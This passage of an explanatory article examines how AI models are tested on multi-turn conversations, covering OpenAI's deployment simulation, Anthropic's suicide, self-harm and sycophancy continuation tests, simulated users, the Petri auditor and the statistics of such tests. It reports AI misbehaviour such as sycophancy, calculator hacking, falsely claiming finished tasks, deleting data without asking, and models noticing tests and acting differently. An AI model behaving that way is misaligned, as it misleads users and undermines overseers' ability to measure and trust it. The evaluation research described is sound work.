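Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, the public collection of chats that Huang and colleagues also used. They randomly sampled 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. The earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are two to three years older.

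Forecasts from WildChat's older conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They were still informative. When the researchers used them to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat's users, topics and dates are also different, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure the effect of the older replies alone.

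*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. Real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Any single forecast is therefore imprecise, but the forecasts can still separate common failures from very rare ones.

They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use. The earlier replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not have this habit, so the new failure apparently did not need earlier examples in the conversation to become common. The two rates could have matched by accident because the topics differed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that calculator hacking spread mainly by repetition.

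WildChat is poorly suited to studying compounding in general. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so their histories contained at most one earlier reply, and many contained none. The average error of 2.44 therefore mostly reflects how well these models' first or second replies can be predicted from old prompts. It would hardly change if the forecasts for turn 15 were wrong by a factor of ten.

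Sheahan and Carroll connect six categories with agent-like work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. The size of a typical error in them is unclear. The same post reports an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so a few extreme misses or a different way of averaging probably produced the larger figure. WildChat contains little work with tools, and the weak forecasts could come from that, the short histories or both.

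Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that tests models in artificial conversations of several turns. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.973. Most WildChat prompts come with much less history than Petri's conversations, so this agreement suggests that the choice of histories may matter less for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail.

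But the models differed widely in general quality, and a large difference will show up in almost any test. Sheahan and Carroll say both rankings may mainly reflect common problems, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. They say they can't tell whether WildChat also measures the rarer, more serious failures that Petri tests for.

### Coding tasks with many steps

Deployment simulation is harder when a model works as an agent. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results.

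They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judge model had to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. With all the added information, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11.6% without that information. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. This suggests that better engineering can greatly reduce the errors caused by simulated conditions, which were the main errors in the ChatGPT forecasts. The replay doesn't test borrowed histories, because the model was continuing its own.

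One turn of a coding agent contains far more of the model's own work than one chat reply. After the borrowed history ends, the model reads its own commands and their results at every step until the turn is over. A mistake at the fifth step can affect the sixth, and the graders will see the consequences. Replaying a single turn therefore captures some compounding of mistakes in agents that it would miss in chat, but it still leaves out any mistakes the model would have made in earlier turns.

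OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The histories came from several models, and GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn for every task. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking. The card's account of the simulation doesn't compare Astra's 34 flags with its real rate in internal use, so it gives no estimate of the prefix error for these tasks.

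A model that continues another model's history might also realize it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In the ChatGPT study, a GPT-5.2 classifier labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all examples from traditional tests. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own histories in those simulations, so they did not measure the effect of borrowed ones. In the coding tasks, where the histories came from a mix of models, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra may be more inclined to think about tests, and the imitated tools may have revealed that some of the tasks were tests. Having Astra continue its own real sessions under the same conditions would show how much of the difference came from the borrowed histories.

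## Three ways of testing replies to people in distress

OpenAI picked its older conversations at random to forecast ordinary use, while Anthropic has used older conversations to test whether a new model can correct course in one that has already gone badly. Anthropic describes such a test for conversations about suicide and self-harm in its account of how Claude models respond to users in distress. It also reports results for single messages and whole conversations, so it measured the same behavior with three kinds of history.

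### One behavior, three kinds of history

In the single-message test, the model receives one message with nothing before it. Anthropic generated clearly concerning messages, such as a person in crisis asking for details of methods, as well as harmless and ambiguous ones. The scores below are for the clearly concerning messages.

The full-conversation test covers several turns and checks, among other things, whether the model asks clarifying questions and suggests sources of help without being overbearing. For the continuation test, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models that users had shared through the feedback button in the Claude app, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Anthropic ran all three tests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation in its own app.

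| Model | Single message | Full conversation | Continuation of an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The figures are the percentages of responses that were appropriate. On single messages, the models are at most 1.5 points apart, and Sonnet 4.5 is marginally ahead of Opus 4.5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 30 points for full conversations and 55 points for continuations. Because single-message scores are close to 100%, the gap in points somewhat understates the difference in failure rates, and Opus 4.1 failed twice as often as Opus 4.5 on that test. But it failed about three times as often in full conversations and seven times as often in continuations.

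### Other reasons for the lower scores

The declines from left to right in the table don't measure the effect of the history alone, because the scenarios and criteria also changed. A user who reveals more over several turns can present a harder problem than one who sends a single alarming message. The full-conversation test penalizes a model for refusing too much as well as for sharing too much.

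A full conversation also gives the model more chances to fail. Anthropic's more recent tests count a conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. If the earlier test did the same and ran for 11 turns, and each reply failed independently at the single-message rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed in 0.986^11, or 86%, of conversations. This matches its actual score, even though the calculation assumes that earlier replies don't affect later ones. The same calculation gives 87% for Sonnet 4.5 and 73% for Opus 4.1, well above their actual scores of 78% and 56%. No other number of turns fits all three models. Harder scenarios or mistakes that led to further mistakes could explain the difference.

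Opus 4.5 did better in continuations than in full conversations, although Anthropic describes the continuation test as harder. One possible reason is that a continuation requires good replies only from the point where the new model takes over, while a full conversation can fail at any turn. To isolate the effect of the earlier replies, Anthropic would have to keep the users' messages from the older conversations, replace the older model's bad replies with good ones, and compare what the new model writes after each version.

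### Recovery and behavior from the start

Anthropic uses the term "prefilling" for placing an older model's replies under the assistant's label. The company says this is difficult because the model reads the dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving.

This consistency can arise without any belief about who wrote the replies. In most of the dialogues a model learns from, each speaker keeps roughly the same tone and opinions, so a reply that resembles the earlier ones is usually more likely than a reversal. The earlier replies also serve as examples to imitate, as they did when models playing an air traffic controller kept answering "Roger".

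According to Anthropic, the continuation test shows whether a newer model can "recover from a less aligned version of itself". This is close to the recovery rate in the two-state example. Anthropic warns that the test doesn't show how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation. That depends first on how often the model goes wrong at all.

A model can be good at preventing failures and bad at recovering from them, or the reverse. Suppose 2% of model A's conversations go wrong and it recovers 10% of those, while 10% of model B's go wrong and it recovers 60% of those. B would do far better in a continuation test, but 4% of its conversations would remain in a bad state, compared with 1.8% of A's.

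A full-conversation test can also miss recovery entirely. If one bad reply fails the whole conversation, a model that corrects itself at the next turn gets the same score as one that gives ten more bad replies. That difference could matter a great deal to a person in crisis.

Even as a measure of recovery, Opus 4.5's 91% applies only to mistakes that older models made. Opus 4.5's own mistakes could be harder for it to correct, because they would tend to come in situations it handles badly. They might also be milder than the older models' mistakes, and so easier to correct.

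### Conversations that already contain flattery

Anthropic also tested its models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In simulated conversations, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the tested model. Another grades the transcript, and people check some of the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. In November 2025, they had better sycophancy scores than every other leading model Anthropic tested with Petri, the public version of this audit.

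The same models did much worse when continuing older conversations. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could sometimes find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

That explanation fits the order of the three models, but Anthropic reports no experiment that changed only the amount of pushback. It also doesn't explain why the models did so well with simulated users, since Opus 4.5 should have been sycophantic there too if warmth alone were the cause. The difference in conversation histories could also explain the results. In the simulated conversations, the model's earlier replies were its own and mostly free of flattery, while some of the older conversations contained flattery that it could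 continue. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, flattery was among the behaviors that carried over more strongly.

The percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. If only half contained sycophancy and the score counted all of them, Opus 4.5's 10% would mean it had corrected a fifth of the cases that needed it. The published account doesn't give the share that needed correction.

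Anthropic mentions the lack of filtering as a difference from the suicide and self-harm test, which implies that it chose that test's conversations because they contained inappropriate replies. That should have made them harder, yet Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them. A model's ability to recover therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of mistake. In a conversation about suicide, the user's messages often show the danger, so the model can respond well without reconsidering what the assistant wrote earlier. But to correct flattery, it has to contradict the earlier replies. Similarly, reasoning models ignored wrong totals they didn't need but lost accuracy after being told to examine a wrong solution.

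### Personal guidance in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in ordinary use and adds a new continuation test. The researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. The earlier replies in these conversations were Claude's own, and real people had responded to them.

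Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy, and used them to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. To test these models, it had them continue real conversations, this time using only ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 drew on what the user had said earlier instead of simply following the objection. It replied that the texts themselves weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

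The continuation test doesn't measure how often the new model gives a first sycophantic reply, so the halved rate doesn't mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations will fall from 25% to 12.5%. The choice of conversations may also favor the new models. Any that were with Opus 4.6 came from situations it was known to handle badly, so a new model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it was sycophantic just as often overall. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had no comparison model trained without the new data, so it can't say how much that training contributed.

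### Suicide and self-harm tests in the latest system cards

Anthropic continues to publish single-message and full-conversation results in its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, explains how the conversations work. Experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. The tested model writes all the replies. These are the results for suicide and self-harm:

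| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Full conversation, no system prompt | Full conversation, with the Claude app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The models again differ little on single messages, but here they don't differ clearly in full conversations either, because the margins of error are so wide. A margin of 14 points around 60% corresponds to a sample of about 50 conversations.

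The gap between the two kinds of test is larger than it was for Opus 4.5. If Fable 5.1 failed each turn independently at its single-message rate of 0.7%, its success rate would take about 73 turns to fall to 60%, so repeated chances to fail are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Strict grading may explain part of it. The reviewers' main criticism was that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, always in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. If one such sentence is enough to fail a conversation, a low score doesn't mean that the model was generally harmful.

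Adding the app's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, although the model wrote its own replies in both versions of the test. The instructions in a test can therefore matter as much as the source of the conversation history. Some of the gain may still come through the history, because a system prompt that prevents a bad early reply also keeps it out of the model's later input.

The new scores can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 86%, because Anthropic revises its tests between releases. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, lists full-conversation scores of 64% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for Mythos Preview. It attributes the improvement to updated graders.

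But some changes between models appear to be real. Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and wrote that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticized the company for reporting safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

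The suicide and self-harm section of the Fable 5.1 card doesn't include a continuation test. Without the app's system prompt, Opus 5 failed 31% of the full conversations, but the published scores don't show whether it recovered later in those conversations.

Simulated conversations may also become a poorer guide to real use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

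### Tests by OpenAI and Transluce

OpenAI also tests whole conversations about mental health, using the simulated users it introduced before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-5 Instant and reported that an update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That figure is for individual responses and doesn't show how they changed over a conversation. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the continuation test is its collection of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

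The two companies' scores can't be compared directly because their scenarios and graders differ. Transluce, an independent research organization, avoided this problem in results published in August 2026 by testing 77 versions of models from several companies with the same 157 simulated users. It ran more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each. Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The tested model wrote all the assistant's replies, so these rates include any effect of its own earlier mistakes.

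Transluce didn't find that models were generally safer in consumer apps than through the developer interface, apart from the apps' banners offering sources of help. Anthropic, by contrast, measured large gains with its app's system prompt. Both results may be right, since Transluce covered other companies' models and graded a wider range of behavior.

Outside researchers would find Anthropic's continuation test harder to repeat. The conversations users share through the feedback button go to Anthropic, and newer software may restrict prefilling. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a safeguard intended to stop developers from editing Claude's earlier context. Preventing such edits makes the model's abilities harder to copy. For Opus 5.5, the safeguard applies to developer accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

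## Choosing a test by the histories it samples

Anthropic's single-message, full-conversation and continuation tests gave different scores partly because they started the model from different histories. A developer choosing among such tests has to decide which failure rate to estimate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the guide also recommends testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. But a five-turn test can still contain none of the model's own earlier replies.

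| Design | Whose histories it samples | What it estimates | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | None | Failure rate on the first reply | All effects of earlier turns | One reply per item |
| Reference history | Correct replies by people or from a dataset | Rate of new errors after a faultless conversation | Recovery, and any harm from the model's own wording | One reply per item, after people have written and checked the histories |
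| Other-model prefix | An older model and its users | Failure rate on the next reply in the older model's conversations | Repetition of mistakes that only the new model makes | One reply per item, plus access to private or public logs |
| Scripted user with own replies | The tested model, answering fixed messages | Failure rate by turn when the user never reacts | Objections, corrections and follow-up questions; some messages may no longer fit, as with QuAC's recorded questions | One reply per turn |
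| Simulated user | The tested model and the simulator | First-error and recovery rates with that simulator | Differences between the simulator and people | Two models per turn, plus checks against people |
| Live user | The tested model and the participants | The same rates for those participants and tasks | Other people and tasks; nobody can rerun it exactly | Pay, time and protection for participants |
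| Planted error | Any of the above, with one reply made wrong | Recovery from that particular error | How often the error occurs, and how natural errors differ from it | One or a few replies per item, plus someone to write a believable error |

A model that scores high on single prompts won't necessarily keep that score in conversation. Li and colleagues tested five models with complete instructions and with the same information revealed over several turns. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped the least when the information was split up.

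### Why old logs cannot simply be reweighted

A company with many logged conversations might try to correct their histories statistically. Pollsters do something similar when they have interviewed too few young people and count each one more heavily. Here, the company would give more weight to logged conversations that the new model would have been more likely to produce. This method is called importance sampling. The weight of a history at turn t is

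w(h_t) = [π_new(a_1 | h_1) / π_old(a_1 | h_1)] × … × [π_new(a_(t−1) | h_(t−1)) / π_old(a_(t−1) | h_(t−1))]

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old models assign to each reply. The users' probabilities cancel out if users respond to any given history as they did before. If the old model could also have written every reply the new one might write, the weighted average is right in expectation, but its variance is a problem.

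Suppose the old model asks a clarifying question in half of its turns and otherwise answers directly, while the new one asks in 85% of its turns. If nothing else differs, each question in the log has a weight of 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 and each direct answer a weight of 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is (1.7² + 0.3²)/2, or about 1.5.

If this holds at every turn, the average squared weight after ten turns is 1.5^10, or about 58. The effective size of a weighted sample is roughly the number of conversations divided by this figure, so 1,000 logged conversations have an effective size of about 17. Most of the total weight falls on a few conversations. A conversation with five questions and five direct answers gets a weight of 0.03. One with ten questions gets about 200, but only one logged conversation in 1,024 has that many.

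This problem is far worse for whole replies, because two models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same wording. Even an average squared weight of only 1.01 per token would grow to 7.3 over a 200-token reply and to about 440 million over ten such replies, which is more than any company's logs could make up for.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem the curse of horizon. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that weighting each step only by the ratios up to that point doesn't always reduce the variance.

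*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes comparing how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids the long product. This works when many paths lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach a spot by several routes. In a conversation, the state is the entire history, and only one sequence of messages leads to it, so the ratio of visits is the same long product. A tester could group histories by a few features, such as their length and whether they contain an error, but would have to assume that nothing else about the histories matters.

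In its deployment simulation, OpenAI leaves the old histories unweighted and accepts the resulting prefix error. A developer who needs more accurate rates has to generate new conversations.

### Simulated users compared with people

Testing a model in new conversations requires a person or a simulator to play the user. A simulator lets the tested model write all its own replies, but it may not write as real users would. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulators with people. Two studies from 2026 did so on τ-bench, which tests how a model handles customer service requests with software tools.

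*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, probably because those models played their roles badly. For example, one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

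The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real ones. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and mention only a first name, while a simulator would add an email address, an order number and the date.

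The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

τ-bench checks success automatically by comparing the final database with the expected one, and the result often differs from people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between the success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% shows that the choice of user changes the benchmark's score, but it is weaker evidence of how satisfied real customers would be.

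In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator alone could change GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks by almost 9 points, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. This set the simulated success rate at 50%. When participants in the United States played the customer, the rate was 45.2%.

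The difference was much larger for some groups of tasks than it was on average. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on those with a simulated success rate of 60%, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Part of the gap in the first group comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time, and would then probably do better in a new set of runs.

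The simulator also matched speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success was 50.6% for the first group and 39.4% for the second. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the simulated rates were off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

For compounding errors, the important part of a user's behavior is how they react to a bad reply. Neither study measured this directly. Zhou and colleagues found that people complained more bluntly than simulators did, and that some simulators changed approach more often than people did, but they counted these reactions over all messages, not just those that followed a mistake.

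In the earlier example, where users objected to 40% of bad replies, the recovery rate was 0.39 and the long-run share of bad turns was 2.5%. If a simulator objected only half as often, the recovery rate would fall to 0.22 and the share of bad turns would rise to 4.3%. The same simulator might also supply every detail at the start, which would prevent early guesses and make the model look better. These two errors could cancel out, so a realistic overall success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

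Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of models, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. In a test of compounding errors, those people should also see some bad replies, so that the developer can compare how often they and the simulator object.

### Petri, an automated auditor

Some simulators try to make a model fail. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models for this. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes it, an auditor model starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what it should try to bring about, and invents a scenario. It then plays the user and simulates everything else the tested model encounters, including the results of its tool calls. Afterward, a judge model grades the transcript for behavior such as sycophancy or deception.

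Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts for every tested model. Three judge models scored each transcript. The tested model usually writes its own replies, so a bad reply can lead to others, as it would in ordinary use.

The scores still don't estimate how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users. Anthropic says they depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring out a behavior, and calls that number largely arbitrary. The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which is good for finding failures but produces conversations in different proportions from those in real use.

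A researcher who wants to measure rates has to restrict the auditor. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disabled rewinding, so that each audit had a single branch, and limited audits to 30 auditor turns. It also removed 32 of the seed instructions, some of which required a partly prewritten reply from the tested model. Even with these restrictions, a rate of first errors would apply only to the scenarios the auditor chose.

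Models often detect that an audit is artificial. Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seed instructions by hand. Together these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3%. They also made opportunities to misbehave come later in the conversation, among mundane details, and some models missed them.

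*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development in May 2026. According to Anthropic, Petri's third version can run a model with its real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in use. That could matter a great deal, since adding the Claude app's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score on suicide and self-harm by 34 points.

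### A protocol that separates first errors from recovery

A developer can combine simulated conversations with planted corrections to measure how often a model goes wrong and how well it recovers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the tested model hold ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, under the product's own system prompt, and score every reply.
2. For each turn, divide the number of conversations with their first bad reply at that turn by the number that had no bad reply before it. This is the first-error rate by turn.
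3. Go back to each first bad reply that came before the last turn. Regenerate it with the same model until an acceptable reply appears, and save two histories, one with the bad reply and one with the acceptable reply.
4. Add the user's next message to both histories and have the model write its next reply several times from each.
5. Report the share of acceptable replies after the bad reply, which is the recovery rate, next to the share after the corrected one.

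In the invoice example, the first bad reply gives 3 April as the due date. The corrected history gives 3 May if the date is read in the British order. The owner then mentions Leeds and asks for a note to the customer, which makes sense after either reply. If the model writes the wrong date in four of five notes after its own mistake, its recovery rate at this branch is 20%. If it writes the wrong date in none of five notes after the correction, the difference suggests that the first mistake causes most of the later ones.

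The model has to write new replies from both histories because some failures would disappear in a rerun with nothing changed, as in the Turn Surgery experiment. The tested model should write the corrected reply where possible, since a reply by a person or a stronger model could also help by setting a better example. If the model never produces an acceptable reply, someone has to edit the bad one as lightly as possible.

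The test also needs two versions of the user's next message. Keeping the recorded message isolates the reply's effect on the model, but the message may not fit the corrected history. Letting the simulator write a new message for each history measures the total effect, including the user's reaction. A large difference between the two results would mean recovery depends heavily on the user.

A developer should also continue some branches to the end, because an error can return after the model has corrected it. Replacing some good replies with other good ones by the same model is a useful control. If that alone changes many outcomes, the effect of correcting bad replies will be hard to interpret.

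Suppose models A and B both fail on 2% of single prompts and on 2% of replies after a good turn. After a bad turn, A's next reply is acceptable 60% of the time, and B's only 10%. The two-state model gives these results for ten turns:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on single prompts | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate with reference histories | 2% | 2% |
| Conversations with at least one bad reply | 18.3% | 18.3% |
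| Recovery rate | 60% | 10% |
| Bad replies per conversation | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Chance of a bad reply at turn 10 | 3.2% | 12.0% |

To tell these models apart, the developer has to count all bad replies or measure recovery. The two rates also help the developer choose a repair. Reducing first errors would help both models, but B would gain most from training on histories that contain its own mistakes, which is how DAgger trained the driving programs.

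### How many conversations, and why turns don't count

The recovery rate usually determines how large the sample must be, because the developer can measure it only after an error. For a recovery rate near 50%, a 95% margin of 10 points in either direction requires about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96 conversations with an error

With a first-error rate of 2%, the share of ten-turn conversations with an error before the last turn is 1 − 0.98^9, or 16.6%. To get 96 such conversations, the developer needs to sample about 96/0.166, or 580. With a first-error rate of 0.2%, the number rises to about 5,400. Planting errors would then take far fewer conversations, although planted errors may be easier or harder for the model to recover from than its own.

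Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simple single-turn tests. A hundred conversations with model A or B would contain only about 17 usable errors, which gives a margin of error of about 24 points for a recovery rate near 50%. That is probably enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 10%, but not from one of 45%. This margin relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact binomial interval would be safer for the final report.

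The 580 conversations contain 5,800 replies, but these are not 5,800 independent observations. Replies in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, and after one bad reply from B, the next is bad 90% of the time. Kish's design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

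Here n is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the average correlation between two of them. For model B, ρ is about 0.51 and the design effect is 5.6, so the 5,800 replies give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. B's average rate of bad replies is 7.8%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points; treating the replies as independent would give 0.7. The design effect for model A is only 2.0, so treating replies as independent exaggerates precision more for B, the model that recovers worse.

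The usual remedy is to treat the whole conversation as the unit of analysis. Li and colleagues randomly resampled their conversations 10,000 times, keeping all the edited versions of a conversation together, and used the spread of the results as their margin of error. The average increase in score from replacing a single reply also depended on the weighting. It was 0.148 when every conversation had equal weight, but 0.110 when every edited version had equal weight, because longer conversations then counted more.

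Regenerating a reply 50 times from the same branch gives a precise recovery rate for one invoice but little information about others. Similarly, if a developer runs ten conversations from each of 58 scenarios, the scenarios are the independent units, so the effective sample is much smaller than 580. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, notes that when a test includes repeated answers to the same item, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported.

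### When fixed histories are enough

Testing with fixed histories takes much less work. The 580 conversations in the example require 5,800 replies from the tested model, more than 5,000 messages from the simulator and 5,800 judgments, before any branching. A test with 580 fixed histories needs only 580 replies and 580 judgments, so a developer can run it after every small change to a model.

Shared histories also make comparisons between models more precise. When two models continue the same history, an unusually difficult user affects both. If the models fail equally often and their failures on the same histories have a correlation of 0.5, a comparison needs half as many histories per model as it would with separate samples to reach the same precision. In self-generated conversations, the models soon face different situations, and some of the difference in their scores may come from the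 simulator.

Fixed histories can also isolate a single skill. For example, a developer may want to test whether a model can use an allergy mentioned at turn 2 when it suggests a recipe at turn 12. If the test supplies a correct history, a failure can't be due to the model dropping the allergy from its own plan at turn 5. This makes the failure easier to diagnose and fix, although failures caused by such earlier mistakes would also affect users.

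Fixed tests suit known failures especially well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that search for new kinds of misbehavior. When they find one that existing tests don't cover, the company checks it and builds a fixed test for comparing models and trying out repairs. The search can be irregular and expensive because the developer needs it only to find the failure.

Fixed tests can also put models in roughly the right order when their failure rates don't match those in real use. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Old conversations give a rougher ranking. For each category of misbehavior, Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models by their failure rates on old conversations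 from WildChat and again by their failure rates in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 over 18 categories, where 1 would mean the rankings matched in every category.

A fixed history is therefore enough for testing the next reply after that history, such as whether a new model repeats a known mistake. It can also replace the model's own history if a sample shows that the two give nearly the same result. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, they did so for unauthorised actions but not for revised plans, so a developer has to check each kind of task separately.

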